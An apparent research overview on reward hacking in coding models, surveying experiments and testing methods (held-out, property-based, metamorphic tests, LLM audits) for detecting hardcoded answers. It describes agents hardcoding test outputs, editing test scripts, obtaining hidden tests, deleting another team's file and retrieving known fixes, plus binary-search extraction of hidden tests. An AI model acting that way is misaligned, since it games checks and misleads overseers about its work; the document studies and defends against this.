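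The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output as the trained ones. On the task with the largest persistent error, all 55 programs that Zhang judged wrong were different, and a search found no signs of hacking. These were mostly ordinary bugs, so the model had no single trick to learn and reuse, which may explain why the errors didn't come to dominate. Zhang limits the conclusion to small models and short training runs.

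In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI describes about 750 coding problems that it deliberately built with 26 kinds of loophole in their verifiers. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the loopholes very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for them. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the tests had missed.

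EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that a tendency to hack doesn't readily transfer from one problem to another in Qwen models.

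Yet Khalifa and colleagues got Qwen3-8B to cheat most of the time after fine-tuning. One likely reason for the difference is that the same edit to the test file works on every Countdown puzzle, so each success reinforces the same action. EleutherAI's models had to find a different exploit for each kind of loophole, and training has little to reinforce when a model rarely finds one.

### Honest programs with suspicious reasoning

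Rewarding only programs that contain no special-casing can still go wrong, as it did in an experiment with GPT-4o-mini. The researchers gave the model coding tasks in which one visible test was incorrect and told it to pass the tests even if that required special-casing. The model special-cased 28% of the time. The researchers discarded those programs, checked the rest, and kept 146 honest solutions together with the reasoning that preceded them.

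They then fine-tuned the model on the honest examples but left out the instruction to special-case. On new tasks of the same kind, the model special-cased more often than before, almost as often as a model trained in the ordinary way on only special-cased programs. When they trained on the same examples with the instruction kept in, special-casing fell.

The reasoning in the examples suggests why. In about a third of it, the model said it intended to pass the tests. In one case, the function had to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test had the wrong answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to satisfy that test, then decided to write the correct logic first and submitted that. Training on this example rewards the correct program, but it also encourages the model to think about special-casing when nobody has asked it to.

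If that explanation is right, a perfect verifier for finished programs wouldn't be enough, because a reward for the result also reinforces the reasoning that led to it. Developers could grade the reasoning as well, although training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide its intentions. The experiment did not include a version with the reasoning removed, which would have tested the explanation more directly.

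The same examples increased special-casing in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1, which already special-cased often. The experiment used fine-tuning with a deliberate mismatch between prompts, so it isn't evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning has this effect. The researchers thought this effect was almost certainly not why leading models hack.

### How often current models cheat

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of models that reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table includes four rates from the tracker's front page. It also includes the tracker's rates for the two Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, as reported in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

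| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that models increasingly cheat on tests. The low rates at the top of the table suggest that this isn't inevitable, at least in Gray Swan's scenarios.

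These percentages cover more than hardcoding. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test also counts tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. A model could have a high percentage from actions like this without ever copying an answer from a test.

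Other published rates come from tasks that no program can pass without cheating. Khalifa and colleagues cite one such benchmark, ImpossibleBench, on which leading models cheated in up to 76% of cases. That figure measures how models respond to impossible tasks, so it is a poor guide to how often they hardcode answers when an honest solution is available.

The habit may also spread beyond programming. Khalifa and colleagues describe earlier research in which Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code. Anthropic published further research in August 2026, which found that models that learn to cheat in training can develop more serious misaligned behavior, according to *AI 作弊率测试出炉* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Zhang notes that accidental bugs don't involve the cheating that seems to drive this spread, but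 did not test whether rewarding them is any safer.

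## Tests designed to expose hardcoded solutions

A hardcoded program earns a reward only if it passes, so better tests are the most direct remedy. Every test needs an input and a way to judge the output, and for held-out tests somebody usually writes both from the specification. A program that stores only the answers to the visible tests will fail the held-out ones unless its default answer happens to be right.

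Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, measured how well hidden tests catch deliberately wrong programs, using sets of 100 written for small Python tasks. A verifier that ran only the visible tests accepted 26 out of 100, and adding hidden tests reduced this to none. This is close to a best case, because Ray designed both the wrong programs and the tests, and hidden tests miss whatever their writer overlooked. Hidden tests may also add little to a careful reading of the code. Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found this when a language model did the reading.

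### Random inputs and a reference program

Writing tests by hand is slow. If the tester has a trusted program for the same task, called a reference, a computer can generate the tests:

1. Draw a random input from the domain.
2. Run the submitted program and the reference on it.
3. Report a failure if the outputs differ.

A programmer can compare a fast path with its fallback in the same way. For the prime task, trial division can serve as the reference:

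```python
for _ in range(10):
    n = random.randrange(1_000_000)
    assert is_prime(n) == trial_division(n)
```

This loop is surprisingly bad at catching the five-case program. The program is wrong for all but three of the 78,498 primes below a million, but it is still right on about 92.15% of the domain. The probability that it passes k random tests is:

0.9215^k

For ten tests this is about 44%. The tester needs 57 to bring it below 1%.

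Better-chosen inputs expose the program much faster. Suppose the tester draws five of the ten numbers from a list of primes and the other five from the whole domain. A random prime has only a 1 in 26,166 chance of being one of the program's three stored primes, so the first prime tested will almost certainly reveal the hardcoding.

That choice would not help with every wrong program. The Miller–Rabin test with base 2 alone is right for every prime and wrong for only 46 composite numbers in the domain. Uniform random testing would need about 100,000 inputs for a 99% chance of hitting one of them, and drawing half the inputs from the primes would double that. If the full table had a single wrong bit, a 99% chance of finding it would take about 4.6 million random tests, while checking every number once would take a million.

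This method misses rare errors and any mistake that the reference shares. It also requires a reference, which benchmarks usually have but someone writing a new program often doesn't.

### Properties and metamorphic relations

Property-based testing replaces the reference with a rule that every correct output must satisfy. QuickCheck, a Haskell library, popularized the method after its release in 2000, and Hypothesis offers something similar for Python. The programmer writes the rule and describes the inputs, and the library checks the rule on randomly generated inputs, typically 100. If one fails, the library looks for a simpler input that also fails, which makes the fault easier to understand.

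Suppose the task is to sort a list of whole numbers, and the visible tests use the lists [3, 1, 2] and [5, 4]. A hardcoded program could look like this:

```python
def sort_list(a):
    if a == [3, 1, 2]: return [1, 2, 3]
    if a == [5, 4]: return [4, 5]
    return a
```

The property is that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times:

```python
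def check_sort(a):
    b = sort_list(a)
    assert all(x <= y for x, y in zip(b, b[1:]))  # in order
    assert Counter(a) == Counter(b)               # same numbers
```

The program fails on [1, 0], which it returns unchanged. Both checks are necessary because a program that always returned an empty list would pass the first, and one that always returned its input would pass the second.

Together, these checks allow only one output for each list of whole numbers. Most properties are weaker. For the prime task, a tester without a reference could generate thousands of products of two whole numbers greater than 1, which are never prime. The five-case program would pass every test because it returns False for all of these products.

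Metamorphic testing compares the outputs for related inputs, so it can work even when nobody knows the right answer for any of them. The tester runs the program on one input, changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, and runs it again. Shuffling a list, for example, should not change the sorted result:

```python
assert sort_list([3, 1, 2]) == sort_list([2, 3, 1])
```

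The hardcoded program returns the stored answer [1, 2, 3] for the first list and [2, 3, 1] for the second, so it fails. Visible test inputs are good starting points for this method, because the original input triggers the stored answer and the changed one usually doesn't.

The method is more useful for calculations that are hard to check directly, such as integrals. The integral of x² from 0 to 1 plus the integral from 1 to 2 must equal the integral from 0 to 2. The function that Claude 3.7 Sonnet special-cased ignores the limits and returns 0.3333 for all three, so the sum is 0.6666 and the test fails. Helff and colleagues' check, which renames the trains in a puzzle, is also a metamorphic test.

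A wrong program can still satisfy the relation. If `sort_list` always returned an empty list, shuffling the input would make no difference. An integral function that doubled every result would pass the addition test.

### What more tests did to benchmark scores

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, showed how much a benchmark's scores can depend on its tests. They built a tool called EvalPlus and applied it to HumanEval's 164 tasks, which had 9.6 tests each on average. For each task, the process was:

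1. ChatGPT read the reference solution and some existing test inputs, then suggested about 30 difficult inputs.
2. EvalPlus generated many more by making small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
3. It discarded inputs outside the domain. The researchers had written explicit conditions, such as n > 0, for 83 of the tasks.
4. It ran the submitted program and the reference on every remaining input and compared the outputs.

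"Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?" introduced HumanEval+, which expanded the HumanEval benchmark to an average of 764.1 tests per task. With the added tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. Phind-CodeLlama's score fell less, from 71.3% to 67.1%, which moved it ahead of ChatGPT.

The study didn't count hardcoded solutions, and at least some of the newly rejected programs had ordinary bugs. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a program that returns the elements two lists share, in sorted order. The program sorted them but then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order, and the original tests missed the mistake.

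As with the prime task, the choice of inputs mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues reduced the suite to about 16 tests per task, including the original ones, and GPT-4 still scored only 78.0%. They chose the tests mainly to catch wrong programs written by other models, planted bugs, or both, while still running every branch of the reference solution that the full suite ran. GPT-4 scored higher, at 86.0%, when they kept only enough tests to run those branches, since a test can run a faulty line without producing a wrong output.

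EvalPlus also found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, which shows the weakness of relying on a reference. One was supposed to recognize valid dates, but missing brackets made it reject the 31st of every month, and none of the original tests caught this. The researchers had to rewrite and retest the reference solutions before they could trust comparisons against them.

Researchers still use these stricter suites, for example in *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026). But a larger suite can introduce new mistakes, as Zhang found with the larger set of MBPP tests.

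### Writing tests after reading the code

EvalPlus generates its tests before it receives a submission, so nobody may have anticipated the particular shortcut a model takes. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, describe a system that reads each passing submission and writes tests for it. A language model carries out the audit:

1. It makes three copies of the project, one with the submitted code, one with the reference solution, and one with neither. An official test that already passes on the unmodified project is no evidence that the submission works.
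2. It divides the task prompt into separate requirements and records which ones the official tests check.
3. It looks for submitted code that the official tests never run, and for signs of reward hacking. To find hardcoded answers, it lists numbers and strings that appear in both the submitted code and the tests, then judges whether each match is innocent. For example, the prompt itself might specify an error message. If the code has a branch for a tested input, the audit model changes the input slightly and runs the code again.
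4. It writes a test for each suspected fault. The test must pass on the reference solution and fail on the submission.
5. It writes a report giving its verdict and the evidence.

A second language model then checks each new test against the prompt and rejects any test that requires something the prompt doesn't. This is needed because a reference solution contains arbitrary choices, such as the exact wording of a message, that another correct solution need not copy. TestJack refutes a submission only if a test survives this review.

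Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 submissions that had passed the official tests of five benchmarks. The solve rates in the table are based on all 8,862 submissions, including those that had failed the official tests.

| Benchmark | Passing submissions | Refuted | Solve rate before | Solve rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5% | 74.4% |
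| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 (18.2%) | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| Total | 4,487 | 1,545 (34.4%) | 50.6% | 33.2% |

80% of the refuted submissions came from DeepSWE, so the overall rate reflects that benchmark more than coding benchmarks in general. DeepSWE's developers had written new tests by hand and intended them to accept any correct implementation.

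Yao and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,545 were reward hacking and how many had simply missed a requirement. The audit model can return "reward hack" as a verdict, but it is instructed to choose a milder one if the evidence is ambiguous, so a count of "reward hack" verdicts would probably be too low.

They do describe an example of each. In the first, GPT-5.6 Sol had to make a music server store the names of album images in its database. The model added the field to the program but never created the database column. The official test checked only that the program could find `cover.jpg` in a folder. TestJack wrote a test that set up a temporary database and looked for the column.

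The reward-hacking example comes from Open Library, an online book catalogue. GPT-5.6 Sol had to move readers' notes from one book record to another, keep any notes that conflicted with existing ones, and report the number of conflicts. The official test had one conflict. If there was any conflict, the submitted code cancelled the whole move and reported the constant 1. TestJack tested the code with several conflicts and showed that the count was wrong. It then tested a conflicting note together with one that could be moved, and showed that the movable note stayed where it was.

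Yao and colleagues say that even in this example, the constant alone doesn't prove deliberate gaming, because the prompt's illustration mentions "one failure". Their stronger evidence is that the code left notes in place that it should have moved.

Another submission passed without storing any answer. The task involved compressing data, and the official test checked only that the result was shorter than an earlier version. The code cut off the end of the compressed data to make it short enough, which corrupted it. A property test that decompressed the result and compared it with the original would have caught this.

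TestJack's verdicts depend on how language models interpret the prompt, and Yao and colleagues did not compare those verdicts with human judgements. To avoid refuting submissions unfairly, they attribute a failure to the prompt if it only implies the requirement and most models skip it. This protects honest submissions, but they acknowledge that it can also excuse an omission that many models make even though the requirement is clear.

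They also tried a cheaper version of the audit on three of the benchmarks. It writes some tests from the prompt, audits a few submissions for each task, and reruns the resulting tests on the others. It found 72.4% of the submissions that the full audit had refuted, at 15.4% of the cost, while tests that SWE-ABS prepared in advance found only 9.9%. However, the full audit confirmed only about half of the cheaper version's refutations, mainly because reusing a test applies any questionable reading of the prompt to more submissions.

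### When hidden tests become the reward

Reported scores can reveal a hidden test. Suppose a grader for the prime task has one hidden test and reports only whether a program passed. A submitter could take the trial-division program and reverse its answers for every n below 500,000. The altered program will fail if the hidden number is below 500,000 and pass otherwise. The submitter can identify the number in 20 submissions by halving the remaining range each time, because 2^20 is more than a million. If the grader also times the program, the submitter can then add a fast branch for that number, like the one for 7919.

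Reinforcement learning can extract a hidden test's answers even when the model has no plan to do so. Suppose the only hidden test expects a whole number from 1 to 100, and the model writes programs that return random constants in that range. On average, one program in 100 will pass, so a model that writes eight programs per training step will take 12 or 13 steps to find the answer. Training then makes the successful constant more likely, and the model learns to hardcode the answer without seeing the test.

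Some experiments have measured how much repeated attempts help wrong answers pass. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of research on verifier errors, describes an attempt to get patches known to be wrong past the tests of SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks, and repeated attempts on 28.5%. Some of that increase would come from having more chances, even without useful feedback. Ray's search had access only to the reward, and it always found a wrong answer that a flawed verifier accepted within four tries. But Ray had planted the flaws and supplied a fixed set of answers to search, and the trials used arithmetic and structured data, not code.

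Generating new random inputs for every score leaves no fixed answers to hardcode, but a model can still learn what kind of inputs to expect. With ten uniform random tests for the prime task, `return False` earns the reward about 44% of the time. If five of the tests use random primes, `return False` never earns the reward.

Developers can also keep a separate set of tests that never affects training. Gupta and Joshi recommend recording the score from a trusted verifier alongside the training reward. A growing gap between the two shows that the model is exploiting the weaker training reward. The separate tests lose some value if developers keep using them to choose between models. Picking the best of 1,000 versions can transfer up to about 10 bits of information from the tests, far less than thousands of training rewards can.

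A model may keep exploiting flaws in its reward even when a trusted verifier supplies some of the training rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which researchers planted flaws that a model could exploit, then switched to a trusted verifier at regular intervals. When they used it every tenth step, the milder flaws only delayed learning. The worst flaws required it every second step, and even then the model kept producing the output that triggered the false reward.

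## Where generalization to unseen inputs gives the wrong verdict

Hidden tests, random inputs and metamorphic relations all check whether a program still works on inputs its author hasn't seen. Many researchers use failure on such inputs to define hardcoding as well as to detect it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on examples of reward hacking and then gave them new coding problems with a few tests each. They prompted a language model to judge each program, answering yes if it was "a solution that only works for the specific unit tests listed" and no if the code worked in general.

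In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld have a category called hardcoded test cases, for programs that handle tests "in a way that does not provide a general solution to the problem". Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, express the same idea as a number, the reward hacking gap:

gap = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of held-out tests passed)

### The case for the criterion

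A grader can measure generalization by running the program, without reading the code or guessing what its author intended. This matters most when agents write more code than anyone can review. Gabor and colleagues point out that held-out tests are also easy to add and usually cheaper than a language-model judge. Held-out tests are less vulnerable to prompt injection, where a submission contains instructions for the judge to approve it.

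The criterion works well on the most blatant hardcoding. One of the 30 tasks in SpecBench is to build a C compiler. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each source file in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

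A search program choosing among Codex's attempts already had a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It chose the table instead because it had only the visible scores, and the held-out scores would have clearly favored the compiler.

### How held-out tests did in EvilGenie

Finding out how often the criterion is wrong requires comparing its verdicts with another judgement. Gabor and colleagues did this with 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. They tested Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each problem, they held out a random 30% of the tests, up to ten tests, and gave the agent the rest. Each agent had ten minutes per problem and could read or edit the visible tests and the script that ran them.

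The researchers then manually reviewed the submissions that failed only held-out tests, came with edited test files, or were flagged as suspicious by any of five language-model judges. Besides hardcoding and tampering, they looked for heuristic solutions, which use a real method that works on many inputs but doesn't solve the stated problem in general. Gabor and colleagues consider such solutions undesirable, but not blatant reward hacking.

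Across the three agents, 14 submissions passed every visible test and failed at least one held-out test:

| What the reviewers found | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 7 |
| Heuristic solution | 3 |
| Legitimate but too slow | 3 |
| Legitimate but missed an edge case | 1 |

So four of the 14 alarms were for honest attempts that each failed just one held-out test. If only reward hacking counts, half the alarms were false. The tests also missed three heuristic solutions from Claude Code, which passed both the visible and held-out sets. There may have been others, because the researchers only spot-checked unflagged submissions.

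Gabor and colleagues found language-model judges more effective. GPT-5, given the problem and the submitted code but not the tests, missed 16.7% of the reward hacking and wrongly flagged about 1% of the other submissions. However, only 12 of the 308 submissions were reward hacking, so GPT-5 missed two, and a third miss would have raised the rate to 25%. The submissions were also short contest programs, and they cite other research in which judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench, where the code belongs to large projects.

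### Bad code that passes

One of Claude Code's heuristic solutions worked roughly like this:

```python
if n <= 3:
    ...         # count by trying every permutation
else:
    print(0)    # a guess for all larger inputs
```

According to a comment in the original, most tests with a large n would probably have the answer 0. If every large test in a suite has that answer, then after a random split neither the visible nor the held-out tests can catch code that wrongly returns 0 for a large n, and holding out more of them won't help. Ten held-out tests are also too few to catch uncommon errors.

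A branch for a tested input can also sit in front of code that works. In one contest problem, a submission calculated the right number but had trouble matching the number of decimal places that the tests expected. In simplified form, it did this:

```python
if abs(result - 33.4) < 1e-12:
    print("33.4")
elif abs(result - 929.0) < 1e-12:
    print("929.0")
else:
    print(default_format(result))
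```

GPT-5 flagged two submissions of this kind as reward hacking, and the human reviewers overruled both flags because each program had already calculated the answer. The formatting may not generalize, even though the calculation does. The prime program with a branch for 7919 is a clearer case, because trial division handles every other number and so no held-out test of its answers can fail.

Code can also generalize perfectly because somebody else wrote the part that does the work. Suppose Codex's compiler had called GCC each time it ran, instead of storing GCC's outputs in advance:

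```python
def compile_c(source, output):
    subprocess.run(["gcc", source, "-o", output])
```

This function would compile almost any C program, so it would pass both the visible and the held-out tests, but the task was to build a compiler. The same function would be ordinary engineering in a script that only needs to compile some files. A program that copied its answers from the grader's reference solution at run time would pass for the same reason.

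A coding agent can misbehave and still produce a correct program. After a failed test run, Gemini CLI edited the test script to remove its time limit. The program it finally submitted was correct and worked with the original script. Gabor and colleagues still classified the edit as reward hacking, though no test of the finished program could have revealed it.

### Honest code that fails

Suppose a programmer writes the trial-division program but forgets its first check:

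```python
def is_prime(n):
    d = 2               # no check for n < 2
    while d * d <= n:
        if n % d == 0:
            return False
        d += 1
    return True
```

A primality checker passes all five visible tests but calls 0 and 1 prime. Testers often choose such edge cases, so a held-out test at n = 1 could easily expose the mistake. The program is wrong on two inputs in a million, while the Miller–Rabin test with base 2 alone is wrong on 46 and would probably pass. A program can therefore fail a held-out test because of an ordinary bug, even if nobody fitted it to the visible tests.

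A slow program can fail a held-out test because its input is larger than those in the visible tests. A recursive Fibonacci function without a cache makes 21,891 calls for n = 20 and about 331 million for n = 40. It would pass a visible test at 20, but at 40 it would run well past the six seconds that Gabor and colleagues allowed for each test. The function contains no answers copied from the tests, although it does violate the specification if that includes a time limit.

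The most common failure in SpecBench was an honest mistake. Agents building a database often wrote separate code for selecting, joining, grouping and filtering data. Each piece worked in its own visible test, but the held-out tests combined these features in a single query, and the grouping code couldn't find columns that the joining code had added. One such database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

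Zhao and colleagues count this gap of 65 percentage points as reward hacking, although they say that the agent wasn't doing it deliberately and that deliberate exploits were rare. But Khalifa and colleagues argue that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking, because ordinary mistakes produce the same result. The SpecBench results support their argument, since weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if the gap partly measures ability.

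A small gap isn't reassuring by itself either. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

Unseen inputs can show whether code overfits to the tests only if the specification determines the correct outputs. In one problem that Tan and colleagues used, a function must flag suspicious transactions and sort them by risk score, but the specification never defines the score. One visible test requires a $30 purchase to rank above an $800 one. A programmer could choose a sensible formula that passes the visible tests but fails a held-out one.

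Faulty tests can reverse the verdict. Nine of the 154 problems that Gabor and colleagues used had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem. In one, the program is given a number N and must find positive integers A and M such that N is the smallest positive n for which A^n − 1 is a multiple of M. When N is 1, any positive integer A works with M = 1, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). A correct program that returns (2, 1) therefore fails, and one that hardcodes 20250126 passes.

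The hardcoding rate on these nine problems was 22% for Gemini CLI, 33% for Claude Code and 44% for Codex, compared with at most about 2% on the other problems. With so few problems, a single submission changes an agent's rate by 11 points. The figures mainly show what agents do when an honest solution can't pass, so combining them with the rates for ordinary problems would mislead.

### Tasks with no unseen inputs

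Suppose the task is to return the number of days in a month of a non-leap year, and there are 12 visible tests, one for each month.

```python
DAYS = [31, 28, 31, 30, 31, 30, 31, 31, 30, 31, 30, 31]

def days(month):
    return DAYS[month - 1]
```

A model that copies the 12 expected answers writes the same list as a programmer who looks at a calendar. Both programs are correct, and no input can distinguish them. The full table of primes is a larger example, but there the tester can still try nearly a million numbers that are not in the visible tests.

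Tests can be wrong even when they cover the whole domain. If the test for April wrongly gives 31 days, a list copied from the tests will contain the same error and still pass. You can find the error only by checking the list against a calendar.

Other tasks have a single answer. If a user asks for a program that prints the sum of all primes below one million, this one is correct:

```python
print(37550402023)
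```

A line that hardcodes a number gives the same output whether the programmer calculated the number with a longer program or copied it from the test. The constant is a complete answer if the user wanted only the number, but it is useless to a user who wanted to see how to calculate it, even though it passes the test.

In the number puzzles that Khalifa and colleagues used, an answer can be legitimate even if it solves only one puzzle. The expression 2 × 3 + 7, which makes 13, won't solve any other puzzle and doesn't need to. The researchers could check each expression against its own puzzle, so they didn't need unseen inputs to detect cheating.

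### Three ways to repair the criterion

A tester could require the program to be right on every input in the specified domain. The tester could also alter the visible tests slightly and see whether the program still works, or try it on related tasks that the specification doesn't mention. The table shows whether each option would correct the wrong or missing verdicts.

| Problem with the verdict | Whole domain | Altered tests | Related tasks |
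|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic solution passes | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Call to an existing compiler passes | No | No | Rarely |
| Branch for a tested input passes | Only with timing | Only with timing | Only with timing |
| Honest program with a rare bug fails | No | Usually | No |
| Correct but slow program fails | No | Usually | No |
| Fully tested domain or single answer gives no evidence | No | No | Yes, but can demand too much |
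| Faulty test rejects correct code | Only if the tester corrects it | Only if the tester corrects it | Only if the tester corrects it |

Checking the whole domain is easy for the prime task, and it would catch all 46 errors in the version that uses only base 2. It would also certainly fail the code of the programmer who forgot about 0 and 1. For a compiler or a database, nobody can try every input. Zhao and colleagues wrote held-out tests for combinations of features that the specification requires, and warn that a finite suite can't prove a program correct.

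They also tried showing the agents some tests of combined features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. They conclude that richer tests help an agent that could do the work but lacked the information, and can make things worse when the combinations are hard to implement.

Altered tests are better at separating stored answers from ordinary mistakes. The five-case prime program is right about 7919 but wrong about the primes on either side, 7907 and 7927. The program that mishandles 0 and 1 is right about all three, so we can presume its errors are ordinary mistakes. Renaming the columns in a simple database query would similarly clear the agents that wrote each feature separately of storing answers. Helff and colleagues used this kind of check on the train puzzles. However, a heuristic solution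 usually passes too, since a small change to a large input is unlikely to change an answer that is nearly always 0.

ImpossibleBench changes the expected answers in its tests so that a program can pass only by cheating, which means an ordinary bug can't cause a false alarm. According to Gabor and colleagues, it found hacking rates of around 0% for GPT-5 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4 on contest problems, far below the rates on their own nine faulty problems. They suggest that models may be more willing to hardcode an arbitrary answer when it is valid than when it is wrong. The method can't judge a program written for good tests.

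When a task has no unseen inputs, related tasks can provide evidence about a program, but judging it by them would also reject honest code. If the tester asked for the sum of the primes below any N, the program that prints 37550402023 would fail at N = 100,000, where the answer is 454,396,537. The user never asked for other values of N, however, and the same standard would reject the honest expression 2 × 3 + 7 and the full table of primes, which has no entry for 1,000,003.

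A fairer test is to have the model write a new program for each related task. Khalifa and colleagues did something similar when they moved their models from number puzzles to ordinary Python problems. The results show whether a model tends to hardcode, but not whether a particular program is acceptable.

Checking the answers won't reveal the call to GCC or the branch for 7919, whatever the inputs, because the answers are right. Timing might expose the branch, but a reviewer has to read the code or watch which other programs it starts to find the call to GCC.

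## Where the hardcoded information came from

Under the provenance criterion, a hardcoded value is legitimate if its author could get it from the specification, mathematics, or facts about the users or the hardware, and illegitimate if it could only come from the tests or their answers. SPEC's Test A includes a similar condition for compilers about information that could only have come from a benchmark.

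| Hardcoded value | Source other than the tests | Legitimate? |
|---|---|---|
| edb88320 in the CRC-32 code | The polynomial that defines the checksum | Yes |
| Bases 2 and 3 in the Miller–Rabin test | A search of all numbers below 1,373,653 | Yes |
| 03f0 and 0701 in the Linux USB table | The HP scanners, which report these numbers | Yes |
| 10 in Claude Opus 4's query-parsing code | None that the model could find | No |

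The criterion also has to cover the choice of inputs. In `if n == 7919: return True`, the answer follows from mathematics, but the only reason to treat 7919 differently from the other 78,497 primes below a million is that the tests use it.

Another way to apply the criterion is to ask whether the author would have written different code if the expected outputs had changed but the specification had not. Suppose someone had wrongly listed 91 as prime in the visible tests. The programmer who wrote trial division would write the same function and fail that test, while the author of the five-case program would write `if n == 91: return True` and pass.

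More formally, let A(S, y) be the code that an author writes from a specification S and expected outputs y. If S already fixes the right answers, the code is legitimate when:

- A(S, y′) = A(S, y) for any other expected outputs y′.

A tester can't determine where hardcoded values came from by running the finished program, because the answer depends on how its author chose them. When the author is a model, its choices are also partly random, so the tester would have to run the model many times with each set of test outputs and compare how often it special-cases the tests.

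### Two identical tables

Suppose one programmer fills the full table of primes with a script:

```python
table = bytearray(125_000)
for n in range(1_000_000):
    if trial_division(n):
        table[n // 8] |= 1 << (n % 8)
```

A second programmer finds the grader's answer file, which covers all one million numbers, and copies it. If the file is correct, the two tables are identical byte for byte.

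The two forms of the criterion give different results for the copied table. It passes the first form because anyone can derive its contents from mathematics. It fails the counterfactual form because, if the file wrongly listed 561 (3 × 11 × 17) as prime, the copied table would repeat the mistake, while the script would still store a 0 for 561.

The two tables are equally good as code because they give the same answers at the same speed. The copied table is only as reliable as the answer file until a reviewer checks it against trial division on every input. After that, there is no reason to trust it less than the other table.

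The script shows that the first programmer can test for primes, while the copied table shows only that the second programmer could find a file. This difference may not matter to a customer who just needs a correct table, but a grader who wants to predict how a model will do on problems with no answer file learns almost nothing from the copy.

A judge who sees only the code can't tell where its hardcoded information came from. Gabor and colleagues told their language-model judge to count returning specific outputs for known test inputs as reward hacking. They also told it that detecting test patterns and returning precomputed answers "may be valid optimization", although the same program could fit both descriptions.

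Philosophers of science have a similar dispute about whether data used to build a theory can also support it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Zahar and Worrall developed the view that evidence has special weight if nobody built the theory to fit it. For Worrall, even a fact scientists already knew can have this weight if the theory explains it without assumptions tailored to it. Leplin objected that a theorist's hopes and intentions have no bearing on how good the theory is. Howson gave a counterexample in which someone estimates the share of black tickets in an urn from many draws, and the same draws strongly support the estimate. Maher's thought experiment is closest to the two tables. One person watches 99 coin flips, lists the results, and adds a guess for the hundredth. Another person writes down the same 100 results before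 any flips, and the first 99 turn out to be right. The lists are identical, but the second person's last entry seems more credible, because 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable method. Likewise, the source of a table matters most for the entries that nobody has checked.

### Models that look up the answer

In 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models, published an audit of how often agents look up answers. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how a language model reviewed 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of bugs that developers had already fixed. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out.

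Cursor then restricted access to the web and to the projects' histories. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. If Opus 4.8 had needed the retrieved fix for every task where it used one, its score would have fallen by about 55 points. It fell by 14, which suggests that the model could have solved most of those tasks without looking up the fix.

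Most of these runs probably involved no hardcoding. The agents submitted repairs much like the ones the projects' developers had written, so the repairs should also work on unseen inputs and pass held-out tests. But one agent obtained the hidden test files and hardcoded the error message it needed to pass. An agent can get the wording of such a message only from the test, unless the task or the project's existing code specifies it.

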